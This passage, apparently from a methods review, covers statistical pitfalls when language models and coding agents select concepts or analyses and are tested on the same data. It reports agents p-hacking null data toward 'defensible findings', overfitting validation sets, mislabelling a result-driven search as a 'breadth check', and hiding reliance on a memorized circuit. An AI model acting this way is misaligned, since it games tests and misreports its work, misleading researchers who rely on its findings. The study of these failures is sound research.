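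In another dataset, from the chatbot-comparison site LMArena, people tended to vote against refusals, often in favor of unsafe answers. Movva and colleagues reversed people's choices in the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest, then trained a reward model on the changed data. Accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%). This is much better evidence that these examples affect what a reward model learns than a held-out correlation would be.

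### Using the same test set again and again

A test set stays fresh only until someone acts on the results. In *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, Shin (2026) had a coding agent search for better ways to combine forecasts of euro-area economic growth. The agent ran 661 experiments across three searches. Only after the searches had ended did Shin compile the test data, which covered 36 quarters from 2017 to 2025, and Shin used that data once.

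On the data used for the searches, the three winning methods had errors 14%, 49% and 19% smaller than those of a simple average of the forecasts. On the fresh data, the first two still had smaller errors than the average, by 5.5% and 19%, but the third had errors 9% larger. Neither improvement was statistically significant with only 36 quarters. Shin describes such results as a guardrail rather than proof, partly because the language model may already have had information about the test period.

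An agent that receives a test score after every attempt can exploit the test set without direct access to it. Suppose it proposes 50 concepts that are unrelated to the return and to each other, and learns only whether each correlates positively or negatively with the return in the same 200 test episodes. It reverses the concepts with negative correlations, then adds all 50 together. In those episodes, the total will have a correlation of about 0.37 with the return and a p-value below one in a million. In new episodes, its average correlation will be zero.

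In 2015 Dwork and colleagues proposed one way to limit this damage, the reusable holdout. When a researcher asks a question, the method compares the answers from the training data and the held-out data. If they are close, the researcher receives only the training answer. Otherwise, the researcher receives the held-out answer with random noise added. The researcher therefore learns very little about the held-out data from questions whose training answers already generalize.

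The Ladder, which Blum and Hardt proposed the same year for machine learning competitions, releases a new score only when a submission clearly beats the best one so far. If the agent submitted its 50 unrelated concepts one at a time, typically only four or five would set a new record, even if any improvement counted, so the agent would learn much less than if it saw every score. It could still add concepts to a running total and keep those that improve the score, so any guarantee has to limit or count the improvements.

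### Do short solutions overfit less?

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, use a version of the Ladder that gives the agent one bit per attempt: better than the best so far, or not. Their guarantee comes from counting. If the feedback can lead to at most M different models, and n test examples are scored between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ every model's test score is within

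√(ln(2M/δ) / 2n)

of its true score. With 5,000 examples, at most 50 attempts and at most seven improvements, the margin is 2.4 percentage points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh, which could be any of about 14 million. With 200 examples, the same formula gives 12 and 23 points, so the guarantee would be of little use in the example with 400 episodes.

People have reused popular machine learning benchmarks for years with less overfitting than theory allows. Bertran and colleagues discuss a study by Recht and others, who built new test sets for two well-known image benchmarks. Accuracy fell, but improvements on the old tests mostly carried over to the new ones. One possible explanation is that successful methods are compressible, meaning they can be described to an expert in a few words. A description that short can contain little information specific to one test set.

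Bertran and colleagues tested this idea on eight machine learning tasks. One Claude agent searched for good models using validation scores. Another compressed the strategy behind each new best model into a prompt of at most 32 tokens. A fresh agent, given only this prompt and the training data, came within 5% of the original model's validation score in 38 of 41 cases. With an empty prompt, it did no better than the first agent's first attempt, so the prompts contained useful information. Replacing the numerical scores with one-bit feedback didn't hurt performance on any task.

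The researchers then tried to cause overfitting by giving agents direct access to the validation examples and telling them to maximize the score by any means. In 38 of 102 cases, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on separate held-out data. Fresh agents with 128-token prompts reproduced none of these 38 results and failed to reproduce 6 of the other 64. Failure to reproduce was therefore a good warning sign of overfitting, at least when it was this blatant.

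The evidence for compressibility is mainly experimental. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 examples, the formal guarantee for a 32-token prompt has a margin of about 20 percentage points. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of guarantee is loose, because most 32-token strings don't describe a sensible strategy.

Their result also doesn't mean that short explanations are safe. "The ball is moving left" is very short, and picking one concept out of 200 takes fewer than eight bits. But with 400 episodes, choosing among 200 concepts is enough to produce a correlation of 0.15 by luck. The eight tasks had validation sets of 5,000 examples or more, and many improvements were large. Selecting concepts with a few hundred episodes and weak correlations is a much harder case.

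### Many small improvements

In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied a system that repeatedly modifies itself, using the same test set each time to decide which changes to keep. In each of 200 rounds, a language model proposed up to eight changes to a program that classifies forest types. The researchers ran the experiment 30 times and used 50,000 separate examples to estimate whether each accepted change had really helped.

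When the system always accepted the change with the largest gain on 2,000 test examples, 75 of its roughly 390 accepted changes (19%) brought no real improvement. With 10,000 test examples, 71 accepted changes still brought none. But the final program's accuracy had risen by 7.0 percentage points, and the test set overstated this gain by only 0.4 points. Reusing the test set therefore led to many wrong decisions without making the overall result very misleading. The individual decisions matter more in an explanation that names ten concepts, because each wrong concept gives the reader a wrong idea about the system being explained.

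Sun and colleagues propose a method called REUSE, which tells the language model only which change, if any, the system accepted, and divides a total error rate of 5% among all the comparisons that could have arisen. After three rounds with one accepted change, for example, there are 3 × 8 = 24 possible histories, each of which could have led to different proposals. Because the method allows for all of them, each comparison soon requires much stronger evidence. The allowed error rate per comparison falls from about 0.0016 in the first round to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ in the hundredth if the system has already accepted three changes.

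REUSE accepted no false improvements and reached nearly the same final accuracy, because most of the large gains were available early. Much simpler rules also worked well against false improvements. Requiring an ordinary p-value below 0.05 for each change reduced them from 75 to 4. A Bonferroni correction for all 1,600 possible comparisons reduced them to zero, but accuracy then rose by only 2.4 points. The experiment therefore shows that requiring strong evidence helps, but it gives little indication of how much harm came from the language model adapting to earlier results.

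Some selectors, such as the one Butler and colleagues used, revise their concepts after every round of feedback. They need three sets of episodes: one for proposing concepts, one for scoring them repeatedly, and one that nobody opens until the list is final. With only 400 episodes, each set would be small, and the final test would miss many real concepts.

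## Can the same data be used for both choosing and testing?

Splitting the data reduces statistical power, and it is sometimes impossible, for instance when a researcher has only one published score per concept. Statisticians have developed several ways to choose a concept and validly test it on the same data. They can widen the confidence intervals, account for how the choice distorts the p-value, divide the information within each observation, or choose the concept without looking at the outcome. But they designed most of these methods for selectors that follow a known rule, which a language model doesn't.

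### Intervals for every possible choice

Simultaneous inference widens the intervals for all candidates until, with 95% probability, every interval contains its true value. The chosen concept's interval is one of these, so the guarantee holds however the selector made its choice. Berk and colleagues used this idea to cover every coefficient in every regression model a researcher might have chosen.

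The simplest version is the Bonferroni correction. With 200 concepts, each interval extends 3.66 standard errors to each side instead of 1.96. The concept "the ball is moving left" had a correlation of 0.12 with the return, with an ordinary interval from 0.02 to 0.22 and a Bonferroni interval from −0.06 to 0.30. With 16,384 candidates, the intervals would be only 28% wider than with 200.

The guarantee is an average over everything the selector might have picked. Neufeld and colleagues tried 90% Bonferroni intervals in their simulation, which has one candidate with a true value of 4 and many with a true value of 0. The winner's interval contained its true value 98.3% of the time overall, practically always when the best candidate won but only 81.1% of the time when another did. Neufeld and colleagues argue that scientists need a guarantee for the candidate they actually picked, though they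 accept that others may settle for the average.

Simultaneous inference works with a language model that picks from a fixed bank, but not with one that invents concepts after reading the episodes.

Coding agents, which write and run analysis code, often try to correct for their own searches. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) examines these corrections. In one case, the agent GPT-6.1-Sol studied how a minimum wage increase affected fast-food employment. It counted the 26 analyses it had run and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70, so the finding was no longer statistically significant. But when the researchers reran the agent on random parts of the data, its count ranged from 6 to 194, and the reruns reported 129 distinct analyses between them. A valid correction would have to include all 129, so the agent's count of 26 was too low. Correcting for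 38 is already enough to raise the p-value to 1.

### Conditioning on the choice

Conditional selective inference compares a result only with other datasets in which the selector would have made the same choice. Suppose a researcher reports a concept only if its z-score exceeds 2, and one concept has a z-score of 2.5. The ordinary one-sided p-value is the probability that an unrelated concept scores above 2.5, which is 0.0062. But the researcher would never have reported a score below 2, so the right comparison is with scores above 2:

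P(Z > 2.5 given Z > 2) = 0.0062/0.0228 ≈ 0.27

More than a quarter of the unrelated concepts that pass the cutoff score at least 2.5, so this result is weak evidence. A conditional p-value of 0.05 would require a z-score of about 3.05, or a correlation of roughly 0.15 in 400 episodes.

The confidence interval changes even more. The ordinary 95% interval for the true correlation runs from about 0.03 to 0.22, and the conditional interval runs from about −0.25 to 0.22. When we already know that the score passed the cutoff, learning that it passed narrowly gives us little information about the true correlation.

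If the selector reports the highest of 200 independent z-scores, the calculation uses the second-highest score as the cutoff. When the second-highest score is 2.9, a top score of 5 has a conditional p-value of about 0.00015, and a top score of 3.0 has one of 0.72. The p-value can be large even when the evidence is strong, if the top two scores are close. If two concepts score 5.1 and 5.0, both are almost certainly related to the return, but the conditional p-value for the higher one is 0.59. Neufeld and colleagues cite a proof by Kivaranovic and Leeb that confidence intervals of this kind can have infinite average width.

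The method requires an exact description of which datasets lead to a given choice. Neufeld and colleagues credit Lee, Sun, Sun and Taylor (2016) with deriving it for the lasso, a regression method that keeps only some of the predictors, when the data are normally distributed. Others have since done the same for regression trees and clustering, but each new selection rule requires a new derivation. Fithian, Sun and Taylor proposed a compromise called data carving. The researcher selects on part of the data, as in data splitting, but then tests on all of it, conditional on the selection. This is more powerful than splitting because the test also uses the information that selection left unused in the first part. But data carving still requires a description of the selection rule, and it has little ready-made software.

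No such description exists for a language model. Whether the model proposes the concept "the ball is near the top edge" can depend on any detail of the 400 episodes, on its billions of parameters and on chance.

### Rerunning the selector

A researcher can instead rerun the selector on altered data to measure how it behaves. Gunsilius and colleagues describe two earlier methods that do this, treating the selector as a black box. Markovic, Taylor and Taylor (2019) reran the selector on artificial versions of a summary of the data, and Liu, Markovic-Voronov and Taylor (2022) trained a classifier on resampled data to predict what the selector would choose. Both methods assume that the choice depends only on a summary the researcher specifies, such as the 200 correlations, and that this summary is approximately normally distributed. These assumptions are reasonable for an algorithm that ranks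 concepts by correlation, but not for a language model that reads the recordings.

Gunsilius and colleagues avoid this assumption by correcting only the p-value. If an analysis is valid when chosen in advance, its p-value under the null hypothesis is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever else is in the data. The correction is

corrected p = p × Pr(agent picks this analysis, given a p-value this small or smaller) / Pr(agent picks this analysis)

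The selection multiplier is the ratio of the two probabilities. It is 1 if the agent's choice doesn't depend on the p-value. In the example with a cutoff of 2, the researcher always reports a concept that scores above 2.5 but reports only 2.28% of unrelated concepts overall, so the multiplier is 1/0.0228 ≈ 44. Multiplying the p-value of 0.0062 by 44 gives about 0.27, as before.

With an AI agent, the researcher estimates the two probabilities as follows:

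1. The agent analyzes the full dataset and saves its code and a description of its analysis.
2. The researcher draws many random subsamples, often a tenth of the data, and runs the saved code on each.
3. The researcher sorts the subsamples into those where the p-value is at least as small as the original one and those where it is larger.
4. Fresh copies of the agent, with the original prompt, each analyze one subsample. The researcher counts how often they choose the original analysis in each group.

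In one test, GPT-6-Luna analyzed the immigration survey that Miao and colleagues had used and reported a p-value of 0.0123. Fresh copies chose the same analysis in 79 of 500 subsamples with small p-values (15.8%) and 32 of 500 with larger ones (6.4%). Under the null hypothesis, the agent would choose it 0.0123 × 15.8% + 0.9877 × 6.4% ≈ 6.5% of the time. The multiplier is 15.8/6.5 ≈ 2.4, which raises the p-value to about 0.03. The result stayed significant, although the agent had clearly favored this analysis for its p-value. In its log, the agent had called the search a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision".

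The main experiment used simulated data on 2,000 participants in a job program that had no effect. When asked for a "compelling, defensible finding", GPT-6-Luna reported a p-value of 0.05 or less in 97 of 99 datasets. With 640 reruns per dataset, the corrected test found a significant effect in only 5.1% of the datasets. The agent had chosen the original analysis in 10.1% of the subsamples where that analysis looked good and in 0.31% of the others, and the median multiplier was 19. The researchers also took data from three published studies and either shuffled the real treatment or invented a fictitious one. In these data, the correction reduced false positives from 97.1% to 5.9%.

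Gunsilius and colleagues also gave the program a real effect on employment, to find out how often the corrected test would detect it:

| True effect on employment | Test chosen in advance | Agent's analysis, tested on new data | Agent's analysis, corrected by reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.2 percentage points | 78.8% | 67.9% | 49.5% |
| 9.6 percentage points | 99.0% | 98.0% | 87.9% |

When new data are easy to collect, collecting them is better than applying the correction. The correction is most useful when nobody can collect more data and the agent has already used all the existing data.

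It rests on several assumptions:

- The researcher wrote the prompt without using the data and did not change it after seeing results.
- The units of data, such as episodes, are independent of one another.
- The test would have been valid if someone had chosen it in advance.
- The agent reports its analysis accurately and can tell whether two descriptions refer to the same one.
- The agent chooses the same analysis reasonably often.
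- The multiplier in small subsamples is at least as large as in the full data.

The last two assumptions are doubtful for concept selection. A language model that can invent any concept may rarely propose the same one twice. Even in the simulated job program, 19 of the 99 datasets had no rerun that reproduced the original analysis, and the method counts such cases as not significant. The small subsamples are a problem because a rival concept with a true correlation of 0.2 has a z-score of about 4 in 400 episodes but only about 1.3 in 40. The rival could strongly influence the original choice but hardly affect the reruns, and more reruns wouldn't fix this.

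Reruns are also slow. In some of the experiments, the agent took up to 157,000 times as long to choose an analysis as the computer took to run the resulting code. The minimum wage example used 3,000 reruns.

Measuring the agent's behavior directly is useful because this behavior varies a lot between models and tasks. On the minimum wage data, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a multiplier of almost exactly 1, but it reported a false "significant" finding in 74% of simulated datasets with no effects. Gunsilius and colleagues also repeated an experiment by Miao and colleagues in which agents' reports leaned toward their assigned beliefs about immigration. The pattern appeared again with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but not with Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6-Luna. A correction based on how older agents behaved could therefore be wrong for newer ones.

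### Splitting the information in each observation

Data thinning splits every observation into two parts, so that the selector can use one part of each and the test the other. Suppose a measurement Y is normally distributed around an unknown true value, with a known variance σ². The researcher picks a fraction ε, draws random noise ζ with mean 0 and variance ε(1 − ε)σ², and computes

Y₁ = εY + ζ and Y₂ = Y − Y₁ = (1 − ε)Y − ζ

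Both parts contain Y, which gives them a covariance of ε(1 − ε)σ². But the noise enters them with opposite signs, which contributes −ε(1 − ε)σ². The two terms cancel, and normally distributed variables with zero covariance are independent. A selector that receives only Y₁ therefore learns nothing about the error in Y₂.

Suppose a concept has a z-score of 2.5 and ε = 0.5, which gives the noise a standard deviation of 0.5. If the noise happens to be 0.3, the selector receives 0.5 × 2.5 + 0.3 = 1.55, and the test uses the remaining 0.95. Each part has a standard deviation of about 0.71, so the test's z-score is 0.95/0.71 ≈ 1.34 and the one-sided p-value is 0.09. If the noise had been −0.3, the p-value would have been 0.014, but the selector would have been less likely to pick the concept. A researcher who tries several random draws and keeps the best result is double dipping again.

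Thinning loses about as much power as data splitting, since information given to the selector is unavailable for the test. Unlike data splitting, it works with a single measurement per candidate, but it depends heavily on knowing the variance. If the true standard deviation is 1.2 and the researcher assumes 1, the two halves have a correlation of about 0.18, so some of the luck that helped a concept get chosen also helps it pass the test. When concepts overlap, the added noise must also have the same correlations between concepts as the errors in their scores.

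Two methods relax some of these requirements. Data fission allows the two parts to be dependent, but the test must then use the distribution of the second part given the first. In randomized conditional inference, the selector receives a noisy version of the data, and the test uses the full data, conditional on the choice. This again requires a description of how the selector chooses.

Thinning is easy to use with an algorithm that ranks z-scores but harder with a language model that reads recordings of games, because recordings don't follow a known distribution that determines what noise to add. A researcher could thin only the returns, giving the model all 400 recordings with one part of each return and keeping the other parts for the test. But in Pong the model could work out the full return by counting the points in the recordings.

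### Testing a whole dictionary

The framework in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, which Jacob Carlson first circulated in 2025 and revised in November 2026, tests every feature that occurs in the data instead of letting anyone choose concepts by their link to the outcome. The features come from a dictionary built without the study's data, by default an SAE already trained on other texts. Each text becomes a long list of ones and zeros that record which features are active in it.

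An SAE may have around 10,000 features. If 100 of them are related to the outcome and the researcher tests all 10,000 at the 5% level, about 0.05 × 9,900 = 495 unrelated features will look significant. Even if the tests find all 100 related features, 83% of the discoveries will be false. A Bonferroni correction makes even one false discovery unlikely, but it may miss many of the related features. The framework therefore lets the researcher choose a number k and limits the probability of k or more false discoveries to 5%.

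To set the cutoff, the computer calculates how far each text's feature values are from their averages and multiplies all of that text's differences by one random number drawn for that text. This removes any real relationship with the outcome but preserves the overlap between features. The computer then records the kth-largest test statistic, repeats the process many times and uses the 95th percentile of the recorded values as the cutoff. Near-duplicate features rise and fall together in these simulations, which makes the cutoff for k = 1 lower than it would be with independent features. For a larger k, the cutoff can be higher, because a group of near-duplicates that scores high by chance can fill all of the top k places. If at least k features pass, the procedure tests the rest again with a cutoff that is the same or lower.

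With 200 independent, unrelated concepts and 400 episodes, the cutoff is a correlation of about 0.18 for k = 1 and about 0.13 for k = 5. The lower cutoff raises the chance of detecting a concept with a true correlation of 0.2 from 65% to 93%, but up to four of the reported concepts may be false, and the reader can't tell which.

The guarantee holds only for large samples and small k. Carlson recommends choosing k in advance, or reporting results for a few values such as 1, 5 and 10. A researcher can check whether k is too large by assigning texts to groups at random, so that every discovery is false, and seeing whether far more than k features pass.

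In this framework, a language model names features only after the tests have selected them. A wrong name does not change the feature's error rate, but it can still mislead the reader. A bank written by a language model would also qualify, as long as the study's data did not influence it.

Carlson advises against first filtering features by how well they predict the outcome. Filtering gives researchers another choice to make, and it could remove a feature that a treatment strongly affects but that is a poor predictor of which group a text came from. Anyone who does filter needs to split the data.

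### A probability for each set of concepts

Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, accept that a language model will propose concepts based on the outcome. Their method, BC-LLM, tries to represent the resulting uncertainty by producing many lists of concepts instead of one. The share of lists that include a concept estimates the probability that it belongs in the concept bottleneck model.

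The user sets the number of concepts, K. Starting from an initial list, BC-LLM repeatedly tries to replace one concept at a time:

1. It removes one concept and randomly divides the data, usually into halves.
2. From the first half, it works out which short phrases best predict the outcome, given the concepts that remain. The language model receives these phrases and proposes about ten replacements.
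3. The language model labels every observation for each proposed concept.
4. The method picks one proposal and compares how probable the outcomes in the second half are with the new concept and with the old one.

The basic version of BC-LLM, which considers one proposal at a time, always accepts a concept that makes the second half's outcomes more probable. If the new concept makes them only a fifth as probable, BC-LLM accepts it 20% of the time. Sometimes accepting a worse concept lets the search explore alternatives in proportion to their probability.

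Feng and colleagues explain why they split the data by considering two extremes. A language model that receives no data proposes many irrelevant concepts, and the search takes too long. A model that receives all the data proposes better concepts, but the method has to accept every one of them if it treats them as already reflecting the data correctly. Holding back half the data in each round lets the method use the held-back outcomes to reject a bad proposal.

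Unlike ordinary data splitting, BC-LLM divides the data afresh in every round, so an episode used to propose a concept in one round may be used to judge it in the next. The initial list also draws on all the data. If the language model reasoned like an ideal Bayesian, this reuse would do no harm, and the search would sample from the correct probabilities. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that language models don't reason this consistently.

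They therefore prove a second result that doesn't require consistency. As the amount of data grows, the search puts almost all its probability on the set of K concepts that best predicts the outcome. The proof assumes that one set is better than all others by a fixed margin, and that the language model's chance of proposing the concepts in that set stays above some minimum. The first assumption rules out the case where no concept is related to the outcome, since all sets are then equally good. BC-LLM would still return K concepts in that case, and the theorem doesn't limit how often a study of 400 episodes would report a false one.

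The prediction results are encouraging. Feng and colleagues simulated an outcome from five known facts in patients' records, such as whether the patient smoked. With 400 records, BC-LLM predicted the outcome as well as a model that was given the true concepts. On photographs from 37 bird families, its average accuracy was 68.0%, compared with 64.0% when a language model proposed concepts only once, but the confidence intervals overlapped.

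The probabilities for single concepts deserve more caution. In a model that predicts which heart patients will return to the hospital, "history of drug use" had a probability of 0.76 and "substance dependence" 0.06. The two concepts overlap and one can stand in for the other, so the low figure doesn't mean that dependence is irrelevant. The estimates are also coarse, because Feng and colleagues kept the last 20 lists of each run and consecutive lists differ by at most one concept. Even a short run of five passes over five concepts, with 400 episodes, takes about 5 × 5 × 400 = 10,000 calls to the language model.

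### How the methods compare

| Method | Works with a language model as selector? | Main assumptions | Guarantee | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous inference | Yes, if it picks from a fixed list | The list contains every possible choice | Correct coverage on average over all choices | Wide intervals |
| Conditioning by formula | No | A known selection rule, usually with normal data | Correct coverage for the concept chosen | A new derivation for each rule; very wide intervals after close choices |
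| Rerunning the selector | Yes, if it often repeats its choice | Accurate reports; at least as much selection in small subsamples as in the full data | Correct error rate for the chosen analysis in large samples | Hundreds or thousands of reruns; lower power |
| Data thinning | Only if it learns nothing about the second part | A known distribution, including its variance | Correct coverage for the concept chosen | Less information for both choosing and testing |
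| Testing a whole dictionary | Only for naming features | A dictionary built without the study's data | At most a 5% chance of k or more false discoveries in large samples | Missed weak relationships; up to k − 1 false discoveries tolerated |
| BC-LLM | Yes | One best set, which the model is able to propose | Finds the best set as the data grow without limit | Thousands of queries; no error rate for a given sample size |

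## What does the selector know that fresh data cannot remove?

Data splitting fails if the selector already has information about the test episodes. An algorithm that ranks correlations uses only the table it receives, but a language model may have trained on the test data or on papers about that data.

### When knowledge is harmless

Kriegeskorte and colleagues state that for a test to be valid, its result must be statistically independent of the selection criterion under the null hypothesis. In the example with 400 episodes, if no concept is related to the return, every way of assigning the 400 returns to the episodes is equally likely. The test keeps its 5% false alarm rate if the selector would have picked the same concept under every assignment.

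A selector can meet this condition even with access to part of the test data. In *Independent filtering increases detection power for high-throughput experiments*, Bourgon, Gentleman and Huber (2010) analyzed the activity of 12,625 genes in 79 people with leukemia, 37 of whom had a particular mutation. Before testing which genes differed between people with and without the mutation, they discarded the genes whose activity varied least across all 79 people. Running fewer tests made the correction for multiple testing milder, and discoveries rose by up to 50%. They prove that, for normally distributed data, this filter doesn't affect the false alarm rate of a standard test.

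Hiding the outcome doesn't always keep it from influencing the selection. Bourgon and colleagues describe a procedure that sorts people into two clusters by gene activity, without using the mutation, and keeps the genes that differ most between clusters. If some genes are strongly linked to the mutation, the clusters will nearly match the real groups, and the filter will select the same genes as the test. Hiding the returns of recorded games from a language model can fail for the same reason, since the model can count the points.

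Even partial knowledge of the returns does damage. Suppose a selector knows how often each of 200 unrelated concepts held in each of 400 test episodes. It picks the concept that correlates best with the test returns it knows, or picks in some other way if it knows none.

| What the selector knows | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|
| The rules of the game and the reward function | 5% |
| The returns of other episodes | 5% |
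| The 400 test returns, but not which episode each belongs to | 5% |
| The returns of 40 test episodes | about 14% |
| The returns of 100 test episodes | about 30% |
| The returns of all 400 test episodes | over 99.99% |

The 14% figure comes from the overlap between the 40 known episodes and the full test. A concept's z-score in a tenth of the episodes has a correlation of √0.1 ≈ 0.32 with its z-score in all of them. The best of 200 concepts typically has a z-score of about 3 in the 40 episodes, which raises its expected z-score in the full test by 0.32 × 3 ≈ 0.95.

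Knowing the reward function gives the selector no such advantage, because the function contains no information about which test episodes happened to go well. If a language model that knows how Pong awards points proposes the concept "the ball is behind the opponent's paddle", the test will probably confirm that the concept has a real correlation with the return, but it won't show that the agent uses the concept.

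A language model can use published findings from other data without affecting the test's error rate, just as a researcher can start with a theory. If a finding came from the same 400 episodes, testing it on them again is double dipping, even if the model has never opened the file. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* distinguishes circular analyses of noise from circular analyses of knowledge, in which a seemingly new result only restates something already known. A test of the second kind may have a correct error rate, but passing it adds little evidence.

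### Training leakage

Economists face the same problem when they use language models to predict outcomes from text. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), in *Large Language Models*, derive a condition they call "no training leakage". It concerns the overlap between a model's training data and the texts a researcher uses to evaluate it. The model's average error in the researcher's sample matches its average error in the target population if

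E[Σ Dᵣ × (q(tᵣ | sampled)/q(tᵣ) − 1) × ℓᵣ] = 0

Here Dᵣ is 1 if the researcher sampled text r and 0 otherwise, ℓᵣ is the model's error on that text, and tᵣ indicates whether the text was in the training data. The ratio compares the probability of tᵣ for a sampled text with its probability for any text in the population.

Suppose a model was trained on half the bills in a legislature's archive, but the researcher downloads a popular collection where 90% of the bills were in the training data. The model is wrong about 2% of the bills it trained on and 20% of the others. Its error rate is 11% across the archive but 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8% in the collection. The formula gives the same difference. The bracket is 0.9/0.5 − 1 = 0.8 for bills in the training data and 0.1/0.5 − 1 = −0.8 for the rest, so the average is 0.5 × 0.8 × 2% − 0.5 × 0.8 × 20% = −7.2 percentage points.

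Ludwig and colleagues compare this to omitted-variable bias, which arises when a study leaves out a factor related to both of the things it studies. Here that factor is a text's presence in the training data, which makes the text both more likely to be in the sample and easier for the model.

They looked for leakage in descriptions of 10,000 bills from the US Congress. In the more convincing of two tests, they gave GPT-4o the first half of each description, and it completed 344 of them word for word. It also completed 60 of 10,000 financial headlines exactly. In the other test, GPT-4o predicted from the description alone whether a bill would pass, with 91.2% accuracy for the House and 92.5% for the Senate. This isn't evidence of leakage, because only 7.4% of the bills passed the House and 6.0% the Senate, so predicting that every bill fails would have been slightly more accurate.

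Telling the model to ignore anything it learned after a given date hardly helped. It still completed 330 bill descriptions exactly, and the number of headlines it completed rose to 73. Ludwig and colleagues also cite a study by Sarkar and Vafa, who asked Llama 2 to predict companies' risks from earnings calls held in late 2019. More than a quarter of the answers mentioned Covid-19.

An exact completion is strong evidence that a text was in the training data, but a failed one doesn't show that the text was absent, because a model can benefit from training on a text it can't recite.

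Ludwig and colleagues recommend matching the model to the data:

- For predictions about the future, use a model with published weights and test it on documents written after their release.
- Use confidential documents that were never public, if their history is well established.
- Draw a random sample from a complete, well-defined collection.
- State the target population. Someone who analyzes every bill from 1973 to 2016 can describe those bills but can't generalize from them.

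They advise against using closed models, because the training data are secret and the models may change without notice. Sending test data to a closed model can also leak that data into later versions. They cite an estimate by Balloccu and colleagues that researchers may have exposed 263 benchmarks to OpenAI this way.

A random sample from a collection meets the condition even if the model has memorized the whole collection, because the sample represents the collection fairly. But it doesn't ensure that a result holds beyond that collection. Suppose a language model has memorized 400 published episodes and their returns, and from many concepts unrelated to return it picks the one with the strongest correlation in those episodes, 0.15. The correlation will be roughly the same in a random half of those episodes, but it would disappear in new games by the same agent. A claim about the agent covers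 all the games it might play, and the published episodes are a sample of those games that the selector already knows.

Ludwig and colleagues treat hypothesis generation as a kind of prediction. If a model suggests using distance to the nearest college to estimate how education affects income, it may be repeating a well-known paper. That repetition would exaggerate the model's ability to find good ideas in new settings but wouldn't make the idea wrong.

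### An interpretability agent that knew the answers

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) found this kind of memorization in interpretability research. They studied circuits, the sets of components in a language model that together carry out a task. Many of these components are attention heads, which move information from one position in a text to another. One well-known circuit, in the small model GPT-2, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, or IOI.

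The team built an agent from Claude Opus 4.1 and gave it six such tasks from published studies, with the components already identified. For each component, the agent proposed explanations, requested experiments and revised its explanations, using 14 tool calls on average. For example, it could measure where a head attends or replace a head's output with that head's output on another sentence. GPT-5 then matched each explanation to one of the descriptions in the original paper.

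The agent seemed competitive with human experts, but so did a simpler system in which Claude received a fixed set of results and answered once. Designing its own experiments therefore gave the agent no consistent advantage.

When the researchers asked Claude directly about the IOI circuit, it listed the heads by number and described their roles without running any experiments. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled the circuit. A researcher who read only the reports could easily have missed that the agent remembered the circuit, because it never mentioned recognizing the task, mostly avoided the original paper's terms, and gave explanations that didn't perfectly match the published ones.

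Claude could also get the right answer without evidence or memorization. In another task, a model reads which object is in which box and then names the contents of one box. Claude said it didn't know of a published circuit for this task, but it often described a mechanism much like the published one. There may be only a few plausible ways to do such a task, so an informed guess can match the published mechanism. Splitting the data or using a model with an earlier training cutoff wouldn't prevent this.

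Haklay and colleagues tested how much the agent relied on its experiments by mixing the IOI results with scrambled copies. Performance barely changed at lower noise levels but fell substantially when the scrambled part made up more than 70% of the mix. If the agent had only been reciting the paper, even fully scrambled results would have made no difference. Its stability at lower noise levels is harder to interpret, because the agent might have relied on memory or found the pattern that remained in the data.

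The published descriptions aren't always reliable either. One paper called a head in the model Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", but in 150 ordinary texts the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. A label that agrees with a published description can therefore be wrong in the same way.

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that doesn't need expert answers. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. For each pair of heads, they swapped the weights that determine where a head attends and, separately, the weights that determine what it passes on. They measured how much each swap changed the model's next-word probabilities. A good grouping puts heads together if swapping them changes these probabilities little. The silhouette score measures this on a scale from −1 to 1, with higher values for tighter and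 better separated groups.

| Source of the groups | Average scores across five tasks |
|---|---|
| Random | −0.28 to −0.18 |
| Human experts | 0.02 to 0.21 |
| Agent | −0.13 to 0.07 |
| Single answer from Claude | −0.09 to 0.02 |

In four of the five tasks, groupings with higher scores tended to agree more with the experts' groupings. But the test evaluates only which heads belong together, not the words that describe them. It also can't detect memorization, since an agent that recited the experts' groups from memory would get the experts' score. Haklay and colleagues present the test as a proof of concept.

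Another solution is to use circuits that nobody has written about. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 84 small networks. Other researchers had trained these networks to follow known programs, such as counting or sorting, so the role of each component was known. Khan, Kohli and colleagues left out two IOI networks because agents might remember the answers. The best agent assigned 79% of components to the correct one of five categories, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common category. Another agent correctly described the whole task for 83% of the networks. Written descriptions of single components scored lower, averaging at most 0.59 out of 1.

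Agents can explain simple circuits without having read about them. But Khan and colleagues acknowledge that memorization remains a concern for circuits in naturally trained models, which people most want to understand. Their benchmark is public, so future models may also train on it.

### Preregistering for the next model

Preregistration offers less protection when a language model labels texts that already exist, because a researcher can try out prompts first and register the "plan" afterwards. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose committing to a model that doesn't exist yet:

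1. The researcher develops the procedure on current models.
2. The researcher registers the prompt, settings, statistical test and rules for which future models are eligible.
3. When a company releases the first eligible model, the researcher runs the registered analysis on it.

Thomas and colleagues tested this on two tasks where any effect had to be false. In one, models classified 100 peer reviews from 2020 as written by humans or by AI. The reviews predate widely available chatbots, so the team counted an analysis as hacked if it labeled at least 3% of them as AI-written. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day had fewer calories about half the time, so an analysis counted as hacked if it chose that day in at least 53% of pairs.

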